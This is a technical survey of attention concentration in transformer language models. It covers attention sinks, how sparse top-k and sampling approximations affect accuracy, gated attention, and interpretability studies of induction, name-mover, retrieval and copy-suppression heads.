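Attention sinks, such as the first token, strongly affect measures of concentration because they can make a head's attention rows very peaked even when its query matches nothing in the text.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured attention in Llama models on web text, averaging over all layers, heads and attending tokens. The first token received 63.2% of the weight in the 1B model and 70.8% in the 8B model. Their table gives identical figures for the 3B and 8B models, which may be a copying error. In the 8B model, the average entropy was 1.21 with the first token included (an effective number of about 3.4 tokens) and 2.61 without it (about 13.6 tokens).

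To see how one token can have this effect, suppose the first token has weight a. Let H′ be the entropy of the other weights after we rescale them to sum to one. The entropy of the whole row is then

H = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a)H′

The spread among the other tokens adds to the entropy only in proportion to their total weight. With a = 0.708 and H′ = 2.61, the formula gives 1.37. The measured average is slightly lower, as might be expected when the first token's weight varies from row to row.

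For a concrete case, suppose the first token has a weight of 0.7 and 15 others have 0.02 each.

| Measure | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| Entropy | 1.42 | 2.71 |
| Effective number of tokens | 4.2 | 15 |
| Tokens holding 90% of the weight | 11 | 14 |

The row looks fairly selective when the first token is included, but the head attends equally to all the remaining tokens. Excluding the first token reduces the largest weight by a factor of more than ten. The 90% count hardly changes, because it takes most of the other tokens to reach 90% in either case.

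The first token also makes the choice of target important. If it holds 70.8% of the weight, the other tokens hold 29.2%. A head needs about a seventh of that remainder to reach 75% of the total weight, and about five sixths of it to reach 95%. This may explain part of the gap between the small counts in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* and the much larger ones in *MOIRA*.

Other models show a similar effect. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels and found that 60% of the attention weight went to sinks, with the highest share in the early layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracked 1,000 token types in several models. These types made up 64 to 68% of the text but received only 18 to 42%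 of the attention, a shortfall the paper attributes to the first token.

Two heads that give the same share of their weight to sinks can distribute the rest very differently. *Sentinel* (2025) measured a few heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 questions that came with supporting documents. Two heads in layer 3 each gave 74% of their weight to sinks. Of the remaining weight, one gave about 82% to the question, while the other gave 72% to parts of the documents that didn't support the answer. These heads may not be typical, because the study selected them for their unusual role in its method. Its figures are also totals for groups of tokens, so they don't show how narrow the attention was within each group.

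These results don't settle whether the largest weight is usually below 90%. An average of 70.8% on the first token could mean that the token has that weight in every row, in which case no row is close to one-hot. It could also mean that the token has all the weight in 70.8% of rows and none in the others, in which case most rows are one-hot. To find out, we would need the distribution of the largest weight across rows, ideally with and without the first token.

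### Queries, tails and text length

The same head can attend narrowly for one query and broadly for the next. *MOIRA* measured how many tokens a group of heads needs to cover 95% of the attention weight. For a given group, the standard deviation of this number across generation steps was 53% of its mean. Between groups in the same layer, it was 74%. A fixed number of tokens large enough for 90% of rows was therefore 2.38 times the average number needed.

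Where a head attends can also depend on the query. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns attend mostly to the separator token. Measuring this head only on direct objects would therefore show quite different behaviour from measuring it on all words.

Averaging attention rows before measuring how concentrated they are can also make a selective head look broad, as with the averaged attention maps of the models trained on trees. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting and adding up the weights in each row before averaging across rows. It also points out that low entropy doesn't show that a head attends to relevant tokens.

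With a causal mask, early tokens have few others to attend to, so including them lowers the average attention entropy. If attention were uniform in a 512-token text, the last token's attention entropy would be 6.24, but the average over all tokens would be 5.25. Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged over all tokens, whereas *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* used only the last one, so their entropies aren't directly comparable.

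When a row has a long tail of tiny weights, the number of tokens required to reach a target share of the total weight also depends heavily on the target. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and 10,000 others have 0.00003 each, it takes 1,668 tokens to reach 75% and 8,335 to reach 95%.

The word "diffuse" has more than one meaning. Lin and colleagues use it for a row with many similar weights. The Mistral-7B survey calls almost every head diffuse, but uses the word for a head that divides its weight among several kinds of target, such as numbers or matching brackets. A head could be diffuse in this second sense and still put nearly all its weight on one token in each row.

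Text length matters too, because the same number of tokens is a smaller fraction of a longer text. Ramsauer and colleagues' thresholds are fractions of text length, so at 32,768 tokens class IV would include heads that need as many as 1,024 tokens. Such a head would count as highly concentrated relative to the text, even though 1,024 tokens is twice BERT's maximum input in the original survey.

How concentrated a model's attention is on a given text also depends on the length of the sequences it was trained on. Adding tokens to a text tends to spread softmax attention out, but *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy, meaning their attention was more concentrated. This held at every test length, including 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

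## Does a model still work when its attention is replaced by a pure lookup or a pure average?

Trained language models often keep most of their accuracy when each head attends to only a few percent of the visible tokens, as long as the method of choosing tokens suits how peaked or broad the attention is. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens works well when attention is peaked but can fail when it is broad, and the reverse is true of random sampling.

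Attention weights alone can't show whether the many small weights in a row matter, so researchers use replacement tests. They change which tokens a trained model's heads combine and measure how much the heads' outputs or the model's answers change. If a peaked head performs a lookup, keeping only its top tokens should change little. If a broad head averages, a fixed average or a random sample of its tokens should do almost as well as the full row.

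Passing such a test shows that the approximation is good enough for the output measured, but it doesn't show what any head is for. A head whose output later layers don't use would pass every test. Most tests also change many heads at once, so a good overall score is weak evidence about any one of them. Keeping the top tokens is also a much looser condition than lookup. In a 32,000-token text, a head that keeps the top 2% can still average 640 values. None of the language-model experiments below limits every head to a single token.

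### Fixed averages

Ramsauer and colleagues found that many heads in BERT's first layer spread their weight over more than half the text, and proposed replacing such heads with Gaussian averaging heads. These give each attending position a bell curve of weights over all positions, with a centre and width learned in training, instead of comparing queries with keys. They reasoned that comparing the content of tokens matters little in a head that averages most of the text. Broad weights make this plausible but don't establish it, because slight differences in weight can add up over many tokens.

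*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced the attention patterns of pretrained models with constant matrices, each the average of one head's patterns over many inputs. Models such as BERT kept most of their accuracy on language-understanding tasks.

A constant matrix can still be peaked. A head that always attends to the previous token has a constant, perfectly peaked pattern and copies one vector at a time. The test therefore shows whether a head responds to content or to position, but not whether it looks up or averages.

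Both proposals concern encoders, which read a whole text at once. The later tests on decoders, which generate text from left to right, mostly keep the model's own scores but apply them to fewer tokens.

### A peaked row and a flat row

Suppose a head can see 10,000 tokens but may read only 100 of them. In a peaked row, two tokens with values of 10 and 2 have weights of 0.60 and 0.38. The other 9,998 tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally, and their values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The exact output is 6 + 0.76 + 0.10 = 6.86.

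In a nearly flat row, half the tokens have a value of 10 and the other half a value of 0. The tokens with a value of 10 score 0.1 higher, so each has about 1.1 times the weight of a token with a value of 0. Together they hold 52.5% of the weight, and the exact output is 5.25.

Top-k attention keeps the 100 highest-scoring tokens and rescales their weights to sum to one. Uniform sampling does the same with 100 tokens drawn at random. A mixed method keeps the top 50, draws 50 more at random, and scales up the weights of the random ones to represent all the tokens outside the top 50. The table gives the typical error of each method.

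| Tokens read | Error on the peaked row | Error on the flat row |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.04 | 4.75 |
| Random 100 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| Top 50 and random 50 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

On the peaked row, a random sample misses both important tokens and returns about 5 98% of the time. On the flat row, the top 100 tokens all have a value of 10, so top-k returns 10. Raising k doesn't help until it passes 5,000, whereas sampling four times as many random tokens would halve the sampling error.

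A short formula explains the top-k column. If the kept tokens hold a share τ of the weight, then

error = (1 − τ) × (mean of kept values − mean of dropped values)

where both means use the attention weights. Top-k is therefore accurate if the kept tokens hold nearly all the weight, or if the dropped tokens have similar values on average. If the values in the flat row had nothing to do with the scores, the top 100 tokens would do as well as a random 100. A head can pass a top-k test for this second reason while averaging thousands of tokens.

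### Exact top-k on real tasks

*MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) tested exact top-k attention, which computes every score and then discards the low ones. This saves little work, but it shows how well faster methods could do if they always found the highest-scoring tokens. The model stayed accurate on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which it has to find a planted fact, but lost much of its accuracy when it had to report the most common words in a text, because that information is spread over the whole text. In some layers, the top 20% of tokens held only 70 to 80% of the attention weight, and dropping the rest changed the attention output by 15 to 20%.

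Chen and colleagues also tested a sampling method that works for both peaked and broad rows. It draws tokens with probabilities equal to their attention weights and averages their values. The expected result is the attention output, and more draws reduce the random error. The head needs to read each sampled token only once, even if it is drawn repeatedly. If the largest weight is a, then B draws include at most 1 + B(1 − a) different tokens on average, because only draws that miss the top token can add another.

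On the peaked row above, 100 draws would involve only about four different tokens and give a typical error of 0.39. About 4,900 draws would involve 100 different tokens and reduce the error to 0.06. On the flat row, 100 draws would give an error of 0.50. Chen and colleagues call the method oracle sampling because it needs all the weights in advance, which makes it impractical as it stands.

They compared it with exact top-k on arithmetic problems hidden in texts of about 4,000 tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods read about 2% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

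| Operations in the problem | Full attention | Exact top-k | Oracle sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 71.5 | 88.1 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 44.0 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 26.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 |

The tokens that top-k discards evidently matter together, even though each has a small weight. But the heads involved aren't necessarily averaging heads. Oracle sampling approximates both peaked and broad rows, so it could succeed with any mixture of the two.

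The test procedure can also make an approximation look better than it is. *vAttention* (Desai, Agrawal et al., 2025) points out that in the MagicPIG tests, the model read the whole prompt, including the question, with full attention before switching to the approximation. By then the model may already have brought the answer to the position where it starts writing. Desai and colleagues reproduced MagicPIG's practical version, which selects tokens by hashing, and tested it on a needle task with many decoys. Accuracy was 90% when the model read the question with full attention and 60% when it used the approximation instead.

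Exact top-k still did well at retrieval under this stricter procedure. Using 10% of the tokens in a 32,000-token text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on the same needle task, against 100% with full attention. Its accuracy didn't change on reporting the most frequent words, but fell from 80.5% to 73.5% on one set of questions about the text.

Retrieval also suffers if the number of tokens is small enough. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Sparse Attention*, tested exact top-k on the same model and text length with fewer tokens:

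| Task | Full attention | Top 5% | Top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact among many decoys | 100 | 99 | 76 |
| Tracking variables | 99.2 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Reporting the most frequent words | 93.3 | 90.3 | 81.0 |
| Answering questions | 88 | 84 | 79 |

A person could complete the first task by looking up one short passage, but the model failed a quarter of the time when each head was limited to about 650 tokens. The passage may not have been among the top tokens in every head that needed it, or other heads may have had to combine information from more of the text. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that whether top-k attention preserves retrieval depends on k.

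### Choosing a method for each row

Desai and colleagues compared exact top-k with uniform sampling for individual heads and queries, using the last 128 queries of a 25,000-token maths problem. Top-k had the lower error when a query's attention weights were sharply concentrated, and random sampling did better when they had a long tail of similar values. Which method did better varied between heads for the same query, and between queries for the same head. Choosing half the tokens by top-k and half at random did best in all three cases they show.

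Whether a head behaves like a lookup in this sense therefore depends on the query as well as the head. Their method, vAttention, adjusts the size of the random sample to each row:

1. Keep the first tokens, the most recent tokens and those with the highest predicted scores.
2. Draw a small sample from the r remaining tokens and estimate how much their contributions vary.
3. Use this estimate to calculate how many tokens, b, the head must sample to keep the relative error below ε with probability 1 − δ.
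4. Draw b of the remaining tokens at random and multiply their contributions by r/b.
5. Add these to the contributions of the kept tokens, separately for the numerator and denominator of softmax attention, and divide.

For the softmax denominator D, the required sample size is

b = (zrσ / εD)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the exponentials of the scores among the remaining tokens, and z is 1.96 when δ is 0.05.

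Without the first step, the formula gives a sample of about 7.7 million tokens for a 5% error on the peaked row, far more than the row contains. Once the head keeps the two dominant tokens, all the others have equal exponentials, so σ is zero and one sampled token is enough.

On the flat row, four tokens are enough to estimate the denominator because the weights are similar. But the numerator also depends on the values, which are either 10 or 0, and its formula requires about 1,540 tokens. So even when the weights are flat, a small sample may not give an accurate average if the values differ greatly.

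Desai and colleagues call the approximation "verified", but the guarantee depends on the estimate in step 2. If the selection in step 1 and this first sample both miss a high-scoring token, the estimate of σ will be too small, and so will b.

vAttention was tested using 10% of the tokens on seven hard tasks from RULER, a set of synthetic tests for long texts. It was combined with exact top-k and with HashAttention, which uses short binary codes to predict which tokens will score highest.

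| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 88.7 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| Exact top-k | 87.2 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Exact top-k with sampling | 88.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| HashAttention | 81.9 | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| HashAttention with sampling | 86.6 | 65.1 | 56.9 |

Adding sampling to HashAttention raised its score by up to about 4.5 points, but adding it to exact top-k raised scores by at most 1.4 points and slightly lowered Mistral's. Much of HashAttention's gain therefore probably came from recovering important tokens it had missed, so the gain is weak evidence that the true tail of small weights matters.

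Questions that require facts from several passages give stronger evidence that the tail matters. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.1 with full attention, 23.3 with exact top-k and 30.6 with a method that included sampling. The effect on HotpotQA was smaller but in the same direction. On 2WikiMQA, exact top-k scored slightly higher than full attention, so the tail doesn't always matter for these questions.

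### Sampling by score

Uniform sampling works best when the remaining tokens have similar weights. If a head keeps very few top tokens, many moderately important ones remain, and a small uniform sample will miss most of them. Joshi and colleagues therefore sample tokens in proportion to their approximate attention weights.

Their method, Stratified Sparse Attention, starts with an approximate weight qᵢ for every token and a budget of k tokens. It finds the number λ for which

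Σᵢ min(1, λqᵢ) = k

The head keeps every token for which λqᵢ is at least 1, where q is the approximate attention weight, and fills the rest of its budget by sampling the other tokens in proportion to q. It then divides each sampled token's contribution by that token's probability of being included in the sample, so that tokens with high approximate weights don't count too much just because the head samples them more often.

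Suppose the approximate weights match the true weights and the budget is 100. On the peaked row, λ is 4,900, so the head keeps the two dominant tokens and makes 98 random draws from the rest. On the flat row, λ is 100 and λqᵢ is about 0.01 for every token, so the head keeps no token automatically and makes 100 random draws. The same rule produces a near-lookup on the first row and pure sampling on the second. Joshi and colleagues' fast version instead fixes the split between kept tokens and random draws, and it was similarly accurate in their comparison.

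The tests covered five models at three text lengths on six hard RULER tasks, using 2% of the tokens. When both methods used the same approximate attention scores, top-k with added uniform sampling did worse than top-k alone in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and length. Sampling tokens by score beat both methods in all 15. Exact top-k, which uses exact attention scores, beat sampling by score in five of the nine combinations with Llama and Ministral models.

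On RULER, the two Qwen3.5 models stayed within two points of full attention under every method, apparently because the tasks were too easy to show the effect of discarding tokens. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, exact top-k with 2% of the tokens reduced the larger model's score from 66.3 to 48.3, while sampling by score reached 59.8. Answers to the competition problems can also run to 32,000 tokens, which gives small errors more time to accumulate.

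Joshi and colleagues also varied how much of the budget went to top tokens and how much to sampling. On the same competition, with 5% of the tokens, they obtained these scores:

| Share of the budget for top tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% (sampling only) | 40.2 |
| 20% | 61.0 |
| 40% | 63.5 |
| 60% | 62.7 |
| 80% | 63.8 |
| 100% (top tokens only) | 49.4 |

Both pure strategies did much worse than any mixture of the two, and the proportions of the mixture hardly mattered. Top-k did poorly partly because its scores were approximate, but even exact top-k reached only 55.4 at this budget.

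Uniform sampling becomes competitive again when heads can attend to more of the text. With 20% of the tokens, combining top-k with uniform sampling scored 65.4 on the competition, against 61.0 for sampling by score. No approximation was best at every token budget.

### Training with token selection

These tests restrict attention in models that learned with full attention, but a model can adapt to the restriction if it is included in training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SpargeAttention2* with two Wan2.1 diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. Their method groups tokens into blocks, estimates the attention between blocks from average queries and keys, and skips about 95% of the attention computation.

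*SpargeAttention2* keeps any block chosen by either top-k selection or top-p selection, which *Twilight* also uses. Each rule fails on a different kind of row. If ten items each have a weight of 0.1, a top-k rule that keeps the top 20% of items covers only 20% of the weight. If an attention sink has a weight of 0.6 and the next items have 0.2 and 0.1, a top-p rule with a target of 60% of the weight keeps only the sink and drops all the informative items.

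Zhang and colleagues illustrated this on two attention patterns from video models, keeping the same number of weights in each comparison. On the flatter pattern, the relative error was 0.415 for top-k, 0.373 for top-p and 0.371 for the combination. On the more peaked pattern, it was 0.166 for top-k, 0.216 for top-p and 0.167 for the combination. The combination did about as well as the better of the two methods each time, but on the flatter pattern its output was still far from that of full attention.

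Training made a much larger difference than the choice of rule. The smaller model's overall video-quality score rose from 20.4 without training to 86.7 after 500 training steps, and the larger model's rose from 45.9 to 88.2 after 100 steps. On most of the quality measures, the trained sparse models scored close to or above the original full-attention models.

Attention also became more concentrated during training. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the share of weights needed to reach 60% of the total fell from about 49% to 43%. At a fixed sparsity of 40%, the sparse output's error fell from 0.49 to 0.41. These changes are modest compared with the recovery in video quality, so the rest of the network probably also adapted to the missing tokens.

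During this training, the sparse model learned to reproduce the predictions of a frozen copy with full attention. Two models can therefore give similar outputs while using very different numbers of tokens, so the sparse model's success doesn't show that the original ignored its small attention weights. The poor results before training suggest that the original did use those weights, although selecting whole blocks by averaged queries and keys may have caused some of the drop in performance.

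## When a head attends to one token, is it retrieving that token's content?

Some heads retrieve the content of the token they attend to, and experiments support this in several well-studied cases. But many of the most peaked attention rows in language models point at the first token, whose content the model hardly uses. In other peaked rows, the head passes on a position instead of a word, passes on information that came from a different token, or makes the model less likely to predict the token it attends to.

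A convincing test of retrieval has two parts. Researchers change the content at the attended position and check whether the head's output changes to match. They also remove or overwrite that output and check whether the model's prediction changes as expected. Researchers have come close to this standard for three kinds of head.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If the text contains "Harry Potter" and later another "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". This works even if the pair never occurred in the training data (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*).

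An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Take the sequence "Harry Potter saw Ron Harry", with one word per token:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It writes the word it finds there into a separate part of the residual stream.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 turns its current word, "Harry", into a query. Its keys contain the stored previous words.
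3. Position 2 matches, because its previous word was "Harry". The head copies the current word at that position, "Potter".

| Position | Current word | Stored previous word | Score for the query "Harry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry | none | 0 |
| 2 | Potter | Harry | 8 |
| 3 | saw | Potter | 0 |
| 4 | Ron | saw | 0 |
| 5 | Harry | Ron | 0 |

With these illustrative scores, position 2 gets a weight of 0.999. The head matches on the previous word and returns the current word, much as a dictionary matches a headword and returns its definition.

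Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and showed that the heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, which ordinary word statistics can't explain.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) added causal tests in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Switching off induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in predictions between early and late tokens of a text. They also changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, then showed the same sudden improvement during training as deeper models. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

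If "Harry" has occurred several times with different continuations, an induction head may average over the matches instead of picking one.

### Name-moving heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The paper identifies 26 heads that together account for most of this behavior. Some detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and three "name movers" attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name.

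To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first layer, applied a name mover's OV circuit to it, and converted the result into predictions. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also overwrote the path from individual heads to the final prediction with activations from sentences containing other names, which showed that the name movers directly shift the prediction towards the right answer.

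On average, these heads put only about 59% of their attention on "Mary". They count as lookup heads because of what they write and how it affects the answer, which is stronger evidence than the attention weights alone.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The effect of switching off a head can therefore badly understate that head's role in the intact model.

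### Retrieval heads

In long texts, a small set of heads copies facts into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a sentence in a long text and asked the model about that sentence. For each head, they counted how often the token it attended to most was in the planted sentence and matched the token the model was writing in its answer. Fewer than 5% of heads scored highly on this measure.

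Switching off the highest-scoring heads made the models miss or invent the planted fact, while switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. Switching off the highest-scoring heads also impaired step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, but had much less effect on questions the model could answer from memory.

This shows that the heads matter for retrieval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the copied content, because switching off a head removes everything it writes. The score also counts only word-for-word copying, so it would miss a head that retrieves a fact the model then paraphrases. That may partly explain why limiting every head to 2% of the tokens hurt retrieval in the replacement tests, even though the planted sentence was short.

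### Attention sinks as an off switch

Attention sinks are the most common exception to the lookup reading. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. About 80% of the model's heads gave that token an average weight of at least 0.3.

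When a head attends to the first token, it receives nearly the same input whatever the word is, so it retrieves hardly any of that word's content. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried almost every vocabulary item as the first token in seven models. In each model, over 98% of the items developed massive activations, which are a few enormous numbers in the token's vector. The normalisation step before each attention layer rescales the vector to a standard length, so these few numbers dominate it and very different words end up with almost the same vector.

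A head that attends strongly to the first token receives little of that token's content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so their attention scores are still high.

The usual explanation is that the sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight when nothing matches, but it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text token. Among the tokens in their example, the apostrophe has the longest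 value vector and the beginning-of-text token the shortest. The head's attention is peaked in both cases, but it adds much to the residual stream only when it attends to the apostrophe.

Models can still need the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the beginning-of-text token can badly degrade models that learned to rely on it, although many of the heads that attend to it seem redundant. Without a sink, the weight has to go to other tokens, whose values are not small. When Barbero and colleagues removed the token from Gemma 7B, the attention patterns became smoother. They also changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the sink was absent. They conclude that sinks keep deep models from mixing their tokens too thoroughly.

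Sun and colleagues propose that sinks also let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong first-token sink. The ratio was 42 to 46% whether the longest training context was 256 or 4,096 tokens. When they left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, so that the model never had to learn short-context prediction, the ratio fell from 46% to 13% with no loss in prediction quality. Barbero and colleagues expected training on longer contexts to strengthen sinks, and it did in their own models. The two results suggest different causes of sinks, but they don't strictly conflict, since one study varied the longest contexts and the other removed the shortest.

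### Models with a real off switch

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, giving heads a proper one should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with different kinds of gate and measured the average attention weight on the first token:

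| Gate | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head and dimension, set by the attending token | 4.8% |
| One per head, set by the attending token | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to each token's value before averaging | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
| Separate for each head and dimension, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The differences fit the off-switch explanation well. A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged. A gate on the values depends on the attended token, so it can't turn the head off for one query and leave it on for another. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. Gates that depended on the current vector cut the sink ratio from 46% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, while fixed gates for each head or dimension left it above 40%. Gates do more than replace the sink, since they also improved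 the predictions of Qiu and colleagues' models, partly by adding a nonlinearity between the value and output matrices.

Some recent models include such gates. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that the Qwen3-Next models use the most effective one. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe Kimi K3, in which 24 of 93 layers use gated softmax attention and the rest use a different mechanism with a fixed-size memory. They note that the published evidence on Kimi K3 consists of benchmark scores and doesn't include measurements of its sinks. Gating didn't reproduce the published effect in their experiments, but their models had only about one million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

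Another approach changes softmax itself. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces it to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller to add 1 to the softmax denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₗ exp(sₗ))

If four tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. With an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, each gets less than 0.007 and the weights sum to about 0.03, so the head contributes almost nothing.

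According to OpenAI's documentation, *gpt oss*, each head in the open-weight gpt-oss models learns the constant as a bias in the softmax denominator. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the head discards the probability assigned to this term without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. If the learned term has a score of 4, four tokens with scores of 0 get 7% of the weight between them, but if one of them scores 8 instead, it gets 98%. The head performs a lookup when it finds a match and does almost nothing otherwise. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned term like this.

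The learned term has not removed first-token sinks from gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the models may still use the first token to supply a constant output, because the term has no value vector and can only switch a head off. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found sinks in a gpt-oss model and strengthened them by altering the vectors in an earlier layer.

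The lookup reading still holds if we exclude sinks and look at what the head does with the rest of its weight. In gated models, we also have to check the gate, because a low gate value can shrink the head's output. The gate's average value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so even an attention row with 95% of its weight on an ordinary word may add very little to the residual stream.

### Large weights on small values

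Sinks are an extreme case of the effect in the earlier four-token example, where a token with under 2% of the weight supplied more than half of the output. When values are vectors, their lengths matter in the same way. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to a token whose value has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 to another whose value has length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the second contributes a vector of length 0.5, so the output comes mostly from the second.

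Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's whole contribution:

‖aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ‖

In BERT, separator tokens often had large weights, but their transformed vectors were so short that they contributed little. Frequent words and punctuation showed a similar pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a translation model, and the lengths of the tokens' contributions gave more accurate alignments than the weights did. This partly answers the old objection that attention in translation models doesn't match word alignments, since some of the mismatch came from ignoring the values.

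Length isn't a complete measure either, because contributions can cancel. If one token contributes (4, 0) and another (−3, 1), the output is (1, 1), which is shorter than either contribution and points in a different direction from both. We can instead measure how far each contribution extends in the output's direction. Here the first contributes 2.83 and the second −1.41, so the second partly cancels the first. We can also measure each contribution along a direction that affects the prediction, such as the one that raises the probability of "Mary".

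With these corrections, the lookup reading still holds as a claim about contributions. A head retrieves from a token if that token supplies nearly all of the head's output, whatever its attention weight.

### Positions that store other tokens' information

Even when the attended position contributes a lot to a head's output, that contribution may not carry the content of the word there, because earlier heads have already mixed information from other tokens into the position's vector. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often reserves space for such information, which stays until a later layer removes it. Menary and colleagues suggest thinking of these vectors as memory buffers rather than as tokens.

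The induction circuit depends on this kind of storage. The induction head finds "Potter" only because an earlier head has stored "Harry" at the same position. If the induction head's value matrix read the stored "Harry" instead of "Potter", the head would have the same attention pattern but would copy "Harry".

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models judging whether a film review is positive collect sentiment from the surrounding words at positions such as commas. Removing the direction that encodes sentiment from every position reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at the commas reduced it by 36%. A head that attends to such a comma may be performing a lookup, but it retrieves a summary of a clause.

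One proposed fix is to trace attention back through the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers. It accounts for the residual connection by treating half of each vector as carried over unchanged.

Suppose token B gives token A a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2 in the first layer, while token C attends only to itself. In the second layer, C gives B a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1. Rollout treats B's vector after the first layer as 40% A and 60% B. It then attributes 45% of C's final vector to B's position, which makes C 18% A, 27% B and 55% C. The second-layer pattern alone would suggest that C had read almost entirely from B.

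Rollout still relies on attention weights, so it counts a sink as if it contributed in full and doesn't show which part of a vector a head reads. Barbero and colleagues sum similar products of weights over all paths between two tokens, but only to set an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another. Changing the suspected source word and checking whether the head's output changes is a more reliable way to find out what the head retrieves.

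Most positions probably keep a good deal of information about their own word. The name movers copied names correctly in Wang and colleagues' test, but that test used vectors from just after the first layer, before much mixing between positions. In middle layers, the lookup reading holds in a narrower sense. The head retrieves whatever its value matrix extracts from the attended position, but that information may have come from other tokens.

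### Pointers and suppression

A head can also attend to a token without copying it, and much of what it retrieves can be the position of another token. The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" contains heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues changed the names and their order separately and found that these heads transmit both which name was repeated and where it first occurred, and that the position had the larger effect.

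In copy suppression, a head attends to an earlier token and lowers, rather than raises, the probability that the model will predict it again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small that does this. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

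The same head is active in the sentence about Mary and John. It attends to "Mary", as the name movers do, but makes "Mary" less likely. You can't tell the two kinds of head apart by their attention patterns.

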